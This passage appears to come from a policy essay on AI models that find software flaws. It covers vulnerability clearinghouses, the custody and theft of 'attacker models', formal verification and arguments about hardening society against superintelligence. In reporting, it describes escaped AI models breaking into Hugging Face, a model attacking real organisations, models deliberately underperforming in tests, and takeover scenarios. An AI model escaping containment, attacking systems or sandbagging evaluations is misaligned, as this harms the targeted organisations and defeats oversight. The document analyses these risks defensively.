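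Restricted sharing hampers science, because readers without access have to take part of the result on trust. The committee may also favour researchers at well-known institutions, or approve an impostor, as most of the companies in the mail-order DNA experiment did. An expert committee should check more carefully than a busy sales department, but once it has shared the data, it can't take it back or guarantee that the recipient won't pass it on. Microsoft doesn't say how many people have applied or been refused, so it is hard to tell whether the committee is too strict or too lenient.

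### The US clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early government access to new models, also required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for flaws so that companies and agencies don't duplicate each other's work. It should also check the findings, decide which repairs matter most and help distribute patches.

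On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative that coordinates work on cybersecurity vulnerabilities but does not order companies to fix them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect a collection of unrepaired flaws. The lack of a stated protection plan is serious because a thief who broke into the collection would get the results of many tests at once.

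By mid-August, Gold Eagle could receive reports, validate them and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Qualifying reports then go to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. Removing duplicates would address Torvalds's complaint, as long as researchers send their reports to Gold Eagle first.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, because sorting reports saves maintainers time but doesn't provide anyone to write the patches that open-source projects most lack.

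Participation is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to share their own weaknesses. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names liability and confidentiality as open questions for them. The main legal protections for sharing such information come from a 2015 law, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in the summer that Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026. If a company's lawyers couldn't tell whether the protections would last, they would have good reason to advise waiting.

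### Might the government keep some flaws to itself?

The NSA helps defend American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws help it do so. The order's section on the clearinghouse doesn't explicitly require agencies to pass on every flaw they find. The government's early access to new models could make it the first to find many flaws.

Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that a government needs ways into the networks of hostile states, perhaps including those that run attacking AI. They can add that a flaw does no harm at home while nobody else knows about it. How long it stays secret depends on the rediscovery rate. At 20% a month, an agency that keeps a flaw for a year has only a 7% chance of still being the only one that knows about it.

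The agency can also lose the secret. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many victims hadn't installed it.

If agencies were known to keep flaws secret, companies would also be slower to report weaknesses to the clearinghouse, because they might expect the NSA to use them. A time limit would help by ending the delay. With a limit of three months, for example, there would still be a 49% chance at the higher rate that someone else found a flaw before the agencies handed it over. Agencies could also give up the right to keep any flaw that reaches them through Gold Eagle, which should reassure companies without affecting flaws the NSA finds by other means.

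### Operators who hear last

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, criticised the executive order for not specifying how defenders will learn of flaws that machines find. Gold Eagle's link to VINCE partly addresses this for software vendors, but a rural hospital still can't learn from it which of its devices contain the flawed software. National Law Review reads the Treasury's statements as a sign that banks will get attention first.

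Private repair schemes tend to help large customers first. IBM and Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, started one called Lightwell, whose early adopters include Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that Lightwell has fixed more than 400 new flaws in widely used Java software. Lightwell's premium service lets selected business customers request priority repairs for the old versions they still run. Other users may benefit when Red Hat shares a repair with the original project, but a small utility company still running an old version may get nothing it can install.

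A small operator can be in more danger after a patch comes out than before. Patches to open-source software are public, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A capable model makes that comparison faster. Anthropic's planned 30-day wait before publishing details therefore only partly protects slow operators, and it doesn't help a hospital that installs updates twice a year.

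Small operators are sometimes kept uninformed on purpose, because each additional recipient could leak the report. But they can often act without the details. For example, a regulator can tell every hospital to disconnect a product by Friday and explain why a month later. An attacker who saw the instruction would learn which product to examine, so the regulator should send it only when hospitals can act within days. For operators without the staff to do even that, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed activity logs.

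## Who should hold attacker models, and under what safeguards?

Testers still have the attacker model after they report the flaws it found. Custody means deciding who holds the model, who may run it, and how to secure it, log its use and eventually retire it. Custody matters most during the lead window, when hostile users would gain the most from stealing the model.

### What a thief could take

The most valuable target is the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learned in training. A thief who has them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the safeguards, and no company will see what the model is asked to do.

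A second target is access to a version of the model with safeguards off. This version can be the ordinary model with some filters disabled, so an intruder needs only a login to use it. A login is easier to steal than the model's weights, but the owner can cancel it.

The third is the tools testers build around a model, such as the program that runs its commands and the instructions that organise its search. A thief could attach these to an open-weight model. When the British government searched its own code, the teams found that their methods mattered more than their choice of model, so the tools may be worth stealing by themselves.

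Finally, the records of successful attacks contain break-in methods that work until the owner finishes the repairs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) warn in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that such records can also reveal a model's weak points. Their paper, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, rates accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation results. A rival could also train another model on long transcripts.

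An owner can cancel a login or repair a flaw but can't recall copied weights, so the weights need the strictest protection. Most people who test defences never need them. Hurel and colleagues describe levels of access that range from sending a model requests and seeing its outputs to reading and changing its weights. Researchers who want to understand a model may need the deeper levels. A hospital testing whether its alarms work needs only the attacker's actions, so the most limited level is enough, as long as the filters are off.

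### Five possible holders

| Holder | Competence | Conflict of interest | Security | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Sells the model | Has to guard the weights anyway | Mostly voluntary promises |
| Government institute | Can hire specialist testers | May want the attacker or the flaws for its own operations | Adds another place to guard | To ministers and parliament |
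| Private contractor | Specialises in attacks | Developers are its clients | Varies between firms | Mostly by contract |
| Infrastructure operator | Knows its own systems best, but may be unable to run the model | May prefer a reassuring result | Often weak | To its regulator, if it has one |
| International body | Would have to recruit | Member states may be rivals | Would have to start from nothing | To member states |

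Developers hold most of the strongest attacker models today and give vetted users access through programmes such as Project Glasswing. But one member with poor security can expose a model to outsiders. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Bloomberg, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

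Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that the group still had access, though it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the weights, so the loss was probably recoverable.

The risk of a stolen login grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of having its login stolen. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%, and with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its first expansion, it is 87%. A programme this large should expect stolen logins and be able to detect and cancel them quickly.

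Government institutes don't sell products, but they depend on developers' cooperation, for example when AISI wants to test a model with its filters off. After the accident in AISI's July tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. The company can therefore decide how thoroughly a public body may test its model. European rules go a little further. Hurel and colleagues report that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define what counts as sufficient.

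Contractors have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since they have expertise but work for the companies whose models they test. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the contractor Irregular, names the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, which is still the main reference on protecting models from theft. Yet a configuration mistake at Irregular later let several developers' models reach real organisations. A firm that understands how to prevent theft can still fail to contain an attacker model, which is a different problem.

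An infrastructure operator would bear the loss from a real attack, so it has a good reason to test honestly. But few water companies could run a frontier model themselves, and each one that tried would create another copy to guard. An international body might reassure countries that don't trust American companies or British officials, but nobody has set one up. As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues knew of no shared international standard even for giving outside testers access.

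No single holder does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the job. The developer already has the weights, so leaving them there adds no new copy. A public institute could decide which tests to allow with safeguards off, and the operator could choose the targets and receive the results. Someone would still have to check what the developer does with its own attacker model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

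In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The document is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

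Embedded evaluators can inspect a company that holds an attacker model without taking a copy elsewhere, which makes them attractive for overseeing custody. They could check who ran a version with safeguards off, who approved it and whether staff deleted what they were supposed to. But they can do this only if the company shows them the records and lets them report what they find.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their argument is sound, because a firm that could lose a much larger contract has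 a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest.

An arrangement Anthropic made later, in October, looks stronger. It gave six researchers from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its own staff's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

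Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need permission to publish. According to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

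Companies have a legitimate concern about disclosure, since details that help the public judge a risk may also help a rival or a thief. But an evaluator should at least be free to say that a company broke its custody rules, which rarely requires technical detail.

Employees also need to be able to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator about a missing log or an unauthorised copy.

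### Five levels of security against theft

RAND's 2024 report interviewed 32 experts and graded the protection of weights by the thief it should stop:

1. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops common attacks from outside, but doesn't cover insiders.
3. SL3 is likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
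5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Because a strong attacker may get past any one barrier, RAND also asks for independent layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

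They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it eases this conflict.

Companies don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to guess. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which isn't designed to stop states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A non-profit task force is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and is meant to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Companies have to start early because secure buildings and specialised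 chips take years to develop. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

One of the main safeguards Thiergart and colleagues propose is to keep a model's weights in an isolated area with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit relies on the size of the weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. Copying one terabyte out would take about 2.2 hours over an ordinary gigabit connection, but more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second (a limit chosen here for illustration). That speed would still carry well over a thousand words of text per second, enough for a small group of testers.

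Such a limit would make a product with millions of users far too slow. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about these limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work. An attacker model reserved for tests has few users, so its holder can accept restrictions that a commercial service can't. But if the developer also sells the model to the public, it must protect the copies that serve customers too.

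For now, holders of attacker models should assume that a determined state could steal one. An operator whose likely attacker is such a state would be unwise to count on the full lead window.

### Rules for a single test

Even excellent protection of the weights does nothing about an authorised user who misuses the model or keeps a login for too long. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for outside testers, and RAND and the SL5 draft add approval by more than one person for sensitive operations. Applied to a test of a water company, they could work like this:

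1. The company names the systems that the attacker may target and the date when the test ends.
2. Two people, preferably from different organisations, approve the use of the model with safeguards off.
3. The developer opens access for that task only, to named testers.
4. Software logs every session, and somebody other than the testers reviews the logs during the test.
5. The logins expire automatically on the end date. The testers delete their working copies of sensitive data and confirm this in writing.

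Limiting access to one task also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login. The second approver helps only if they check independently. Prompt review of logs might have exposed the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview before journalists did. Making access expire protects against forgotten accounts, which Hurel and colleagues single out because an intruder could use one unnoticed for a long time.

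These rules add paperwork, so a tester in a hurry will be tempted to request one broad permission for a whole year, which would undo much of the benefit. It would be better to approve routine tests on sealed networks quickly and save the slow procedure for the most capable models and for any test with internet access.

### Should anyone keep the attacker afterwards?

Testers have good reasons to keep an attacker model for a while. They need it to check that repairs work, since a different attacker might fail only because it is weaker. Investigators may need it too, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5 to find out why the model had attacked real organisations.

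The argument for deleting an attacker model is that any copy could be stolen and its holders may find new uses for it. Deletion would protect people most while the model is more capable than those available to hostile users, which is also when defenders most need it for repeat tests. The protection shrinks as hostile users catch up. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, deleting the old attacker protects almost nobody, and keeping it helps little because testers can use the open one.

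A reasonable compromise is for the developer to keep one well-guarded copy until a fixed review date, while everyone else loses access when their test ends. If the model exists only for testing, it should be deleted at the review unless someone again makes the case for keeping it. Deleting a model that the company also sells would achieve little, so the aim there should be to withdraw permission to run it without filters.

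Logs need different treatment because they can contain evidence of past incidents. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching old test records, and deleting all records after a month would have destroyed some of that evidence. Once the repairs are done, testers can remove passwords and working attack code from the logs and keep the rest under restricted access.

### Smallpox, kept for research since 1999

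Governments have faced a similar question with variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and have argued for decades about whether to keep it. Two laboratories are authorised to hold it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state centre. The World Health Organization (WHO) supervises both. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee with members from all WHO regions oversees every experiment with the live virus, the distribution of its DNA and the inspection of both sites.

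Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in the 1990s an earlier WHO committee of ten unanimously concluded that the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the smallpox virus's value for research. The two laboratories were supposed to destroy their stocks in 1999. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication*, written by critics of retention, says that Russia and the United States refused, and that WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, then repeatedly authorised "temporary retention".

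The official reason for keeping the smallpox virus is to prepare defences. WHO says the research programme for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing stored samples and developing diagnostic tests, with the aim of producing countermeasures. Opponents doubt that this requires the live virus. In The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, the physician Gareth Williams argues that researchers have thoroughly sequenced many strains and can make the key proteins in a laboratory. He also argues that the stocks had contributed little to science over the previous 30 years.

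Synthetic biology then changed the argument. The Scientist reports that three researchers led by Inger Damon of the CDC called for more vaccine research because somebody could now recreate the virus. WHO noted in 2019 that common laboratory procedures and public information were enough to make it. This weakens the case for destroying the two stocks, since doing so would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. The case for keeping them is also weaker, because scientists who urgently needed the virus could make it again. In 2024, the Assembly again endorsed keeping the stocks and planned its next review for 2029 or sooner.

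The inspections are a useful model for AI. Outsiders are supposed to visit each site every two years, and WHO (2026) found nothing at the CDC this spring that needed immediate correction. But WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years. The pandemic probably explains much of the gap, but inspections that stop in a crisis may be missing when people most need them.

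AI models differ from smallpox stocks in several ways. An inspector can examine a freezer and its inventory, but someone can copy a model file perfectly without leaving any trace in the original, so no inspection can prove that only two copies exist. Smallpox also has no commercial use, whereas AI companies sell their strongest models and have to keep them running for customers.

The biggest difference is that other companies can train their own equally capable models without stealing anything. Leaked know-how may help them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), it is harder to contain than weights, because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Two secure repositories for Mythos Preview would not have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-5.5. Custody of an attacker model can therefore help to protect people only while the lead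 window lasts, whereas custody of the virus has helped for decades.

An attacker model goes out of date, unlike stored smallpox virus, which is still the virus a vaccine would have to stop. Last year's model is a poor test of a defence against next year's, so the argument that has kept smallpox in storage since 1999 applies to an attacker model for perhaps a year or two. Like smallpox, attacker models still need to have few holders, approved purposes and outside inspections. They also need a retirement date that is harder to postpone than the 1999 date for destroying the smallpox stocks.

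### When safeguards lock out the defenders

Tight custody can also hurt people who are under attack. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The team first turned to commercial frontier models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

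The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own computers, so no stolen passwords or attack data left the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

The refusals delayed Hugging Face, though it doesn't say by how long. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, which suggests that responders don't always need the strongest model. But Hugging Face is in the business of hosting AI models and had the machines and staff to change plans in the middle of an attack, while a rural hospital would probably have been left without help.

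Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This is fair, since a filter that accepted every claim to be a victim would soon be useless against criminals. The providers had to judge the request by its content during the emergency, although they could have checked the customer's identity months earlier. Vetted-access programmes can solve this for organisations that enrol in advance. A provider can also allow its models to read attack logs without allowing them to run attacks, since reading logs is much less dangerous.

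Hugging Face advises choosing and vetting a capable model before an incident and having it ready to run in-house. Organisations that can't afford this could sign up in advance with a security firm that can. They should also test the arrangement on an old attack log, so that they don't lose time during a break-in finding out that the model refuses to help.

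## Can a defence be trusted without being attacked?

Defenders can sometimes show that a defence works without running an attacker model, which leaves no model to guard. To do this, they need an argument that covers every attacker of a given kind. For example, no hacker, however capable, can use a computer to open a valve that has no motor. That argument doesn't cover an intruder who opens the valve with a wrench, so defenders still have to decide which kinds of attacker to plan for.

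### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification applies this idea to software. Engineers write a specification, which states what a program must always or never do. They also need a mathematical model of how the program and the computer running it behave. They then prove that the model meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

Suppose a program must never write outside a certain block of memory, since attackers often break in through such errors. Engineers first prove that the program starts inside the block. They then prove that whenever it is inside, every possible next step keeps it inside, whatever input it receives. Together, these proofs show that no sequence of steps can take it outside, including sequences nobody has thought of. Testing can't show this, because even a program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18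 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion every second would take 585 years.

According to *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, a proof that software meets its specification rules out every class of bug that the specification captures. A more capable attacker therefore gains nothing by searching harder for those bugs.

### The seL4 kernel and the helicopter

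The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code does nothing the description doesn't allow. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof took about 20 person-years.

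A program on seL4 can act only through "capabilities", each of which refers to an object and lists what the holder may do with it. Further proofs show that no program can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's access policy allows. The seL4 Foundation reports that a proof for 64-bit Arm processors now also shows that programs can't read each other's data without permission.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a test on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a red team got far enough into the original version to be able to crash it or send it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then moved the mission computer's software onto seL4 and split it into isolated partitions. They rewrote critical parts in a safer programming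 language but left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

The red team then spent six weeks trying to break in and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Next, the testers gave the team full control of the camera partition, and it couldn't break out of it. In February 2017 they repeated the attack in flight, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA says two pilots), and used a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely.

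A failed attack by human hackers would be weak evidence on its own that a stronger attacker would also fail. The proof adds a reason to expect this, because if its assumptions hold, nothing in the camera partition can alter the rest of the system. The red team had all the code and documentation, and part of its job was to find assumptions the researchers had missed.

DARPA slightly overstates the result when it says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition. The proof for the program that sets up the partitions covered a precise model, not the actual code. Much of the helicopter's other software had no proof, and the argument linking the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

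### AI that writes the proofs

Proofs have been rare because they take so much work. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) notes that the developers of the seL4 kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing it. The blogger then wrote part of a decompression program, and several language models proved strong statements about it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the code to complete the proofs, and the blogger warns that the method may not scale to larger systems.

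Researchers have also used AI to prove theorems from seL4 itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project, while the best previous score was 27.06% on a different set of 340. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark. But people had already proved these theorems, and Zhang and colleagues gave their model the relevant definitions and earlier results. Verifying a new kernel would also require working out which theorems to prove.

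AI agents have written an entire compression library, lean-zip, along with its proofs. The work took about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*. The library's main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data below about a gigabyte returns exactly the original.

The model that writes a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. If the model deliberately underperforms, it produces no proof. This is a big advantage over using the model as an attacker, where deliberate underperformance can make a bad defence look good.

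### What a proof leaves out

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked lean-zip after its proofs and documentation had been removed. After 105 million automated runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One let a malicious file crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The other was a memory error in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proofs.

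A proof can also be correct without showing that a defence is secure. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote verified security software, but in one case nobody had specified the property that mattered. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that reviewers found defects in specifications, including published standards. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of existing software often omit important behaviour. An attacker could exploit the omitted behaviour.

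Software that checks proofs can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that let Lean accept a nonsense proof of the theorem. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was outside Lean's core checker, and a user who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. A second, independent checker would make such errors easier to catch.

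seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still fail in the seL4 kernel. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code (on one type of processor) are correct, and that another 1,200 lines start the kernel properly. They also assume that devices that write directly to memory do so correctly. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing leaks, where a program infers a secret from how long something takes. The foundation considers these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof.

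Testers can concentrate on such a list, which is far shorter than the whole system. They shouldn't assume the hardware is secure. *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026) reports that a small team with Anthropic's model took less than a week to bypass a hardware-assisted protection that Apple had spent five years building. Apple's protection isn't a proof like seL4's, so the bypass doesn't refute seL4's proof. That proof also doesn't cover people's decisions. If an administrator gives the wrong program access to the pumps, seL4 will enforce those permissions.

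### Defences that rest on physics or spare capacity

Some defences need no mathematics because they work in the same way whatever the attacker knows.

| Defence | What doesn't matter | How it can still fail | A test without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls with no network connection | The hacker's skill at a distance | Someone plugs in an infected USB stick, or forgets an old modem | Search for connections and try to send a signal |
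| Manual operation | How the computers failed | Few staff remember how to do it | Run the plant by hand for a shift |
| Stockpiled respirators | Which airborne germ is spreading | Masks leak, have expired or are in the wrong city | Measure leaks with a harmless aerosol, and practise handing the masks out |
| Offline backups | How the attacker destroyed the data | The copy is incomplete or contains the intruder | Restore everything onto spare machines |

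Cleaner air is another defence of this kind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Rapid detection and quarantine might cut it another threefold, and stronger immune systems another 1.5-fold. Together that would be an 18-fold reduction, but these are rough guesses, and he gives an overall range of 10 to 20.

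Buterin thinks this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one. An 18-fold reduction would bring it to between 0.7 and 1, which is barely enough, and a 10-fold reduction would be too small. If half of all infections happened in places without the cleaner air, the reduction from cleaner air would fall from fourfold to 1.6-fold, and the total reduction would fall to about 7-fold. Measles would then keep spreading, but a virus that each patient passes to three others would die out. Engineers can use harmless particles to measure how well a room's air is cleaned, so testing this part of the estimate doesn't require a dangerous germ.

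### Causing the failure directly

Recovery is the easiest defence to test without an attacker, because defenders can cause the damage themselves. A hospital can treat its patient records as lost, restore them from an offline backup onto spare machines, and time the work. A water company can disconnect its control computers for a shift while staff run the pumps by hand. The drill might interrupt the water supply, so the company should start at a quiet hour with the computers ready to reconnect. But because the drill doesn't use an AI attacker, there is no risk of one escaping and breaking into another company.

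Suppose an outage costs a company £50,000 an hour and recovery takes 60 hours in the first drill (both figures are invented). If repairs and practice cut recovery to 12 hours, the loss falls from £3 million to £600,000, whether the attacker is a teenager or an advanced AI. Drills are also safe enough to repeat, so the company can build a long record of clean runs without risking an accident with an attacker model.

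A real attack can be worse than a drill, however, because the attacker may choose the busiest day, destroy the backups as well, or stay in the network to sabotage the recovery. Defenders can rehearse some of this by removing the main system and its newest backups together. A hidden intruder is harder to plan for. If one got in nine months before attacking, a company that keeps backups for only six months would have none from before the break-in, and restoring its data could let the intruder back in. Even a well-rehearsed recovery cannot undo the theft of secrets or bring back people who have died.

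### Could any hardening stop a superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that hardening society's defences almost surely wouldn't stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In an online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they say that if American companies refused to make dangerous DNA, a laboratory elsewhere might do it for enough money. If defenders closed that route too, the AI could buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or start a religion. They think it would most likely use a channel nobody can anticipate today.

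They also doubt that AI could do the hardening for us. Weaker AI would fix only superficial problems, and an AI that could secure the internet completely against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous too. This resembles the circularity of testing, except that here the dangerous AI is the defender. They conclude that a rogue superintelligence has to be stopped before anyone creates it.

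Buterin wrote his essay before the book appeared, in response to a different work, *AI 2027*. In the version of that scenario he examines, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. He objects that in this scenario the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings. He also expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in software, because developers will use AI to find bugs and write proofs before release.

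He argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking, provided it doesn't control local security forces, can't hack every defence at once and hasn't persuaded people not to defend themselves. He doesn't predict a clean victory, and he concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that is the likely case. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a forum discussion, he says that a six-month lead is probably too big when progress is very fast. He adds that the only AIs capable of designing the defences might be the hostile ones, which could work on impressive projects while neglecting any that would stop them. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay matters less if physical infrastructure takes years to build, and that companies could compare the AI's proposals with those of human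 experts. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, warns that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in proof checkers. The Lean bug makes this warning more credible, because a much weaker model helped find it.

### Attackers only somewhat better than experts

The objection about unknown channels is weaker when the attacker is an AI only moderately better than human experts. In tests so far, models have mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as the default passwords in Booz Allen's laboratory. A somewhat better attacker would probably combine weaknesses in ways nobody expected, but a proof that two programs are isolated covers those combinations too, as long as its assumptions hold. Defenders also don't need to have anticipated the channel to recover from an attack. For example, staff who can run the pumps by hand can do so however the computers failed.

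Defence against such an attacker also doesn't require an AI that can close every gap. Today's models already write useful proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point that capable defenders are dangerous, since models from the same companies have broken into real organisations. But a model that writes proofs is much easier to contain than an attacker in a realistic test, because it needs no internet access and a checker can verify its work.

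Buterin's reply also has weak points against such attackers. He is probably right that defenders' tools will improve, but people still have to install what those tools produce, and repairs already lag far behind the discovery of flaws. A high chance of failure also might not deter an attacker as reckless as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Hardening could protect a limited set of vital functions against moderately superhuman attackers if engineers can specify those functions precisely, isolate them and restore them by hand. A hospital's drug pumps are a better candidate than its email. Even a perfect proof and a flawless drill would not settle whether hardening works against a superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to attack through something that neither the proof nor the drill covered.
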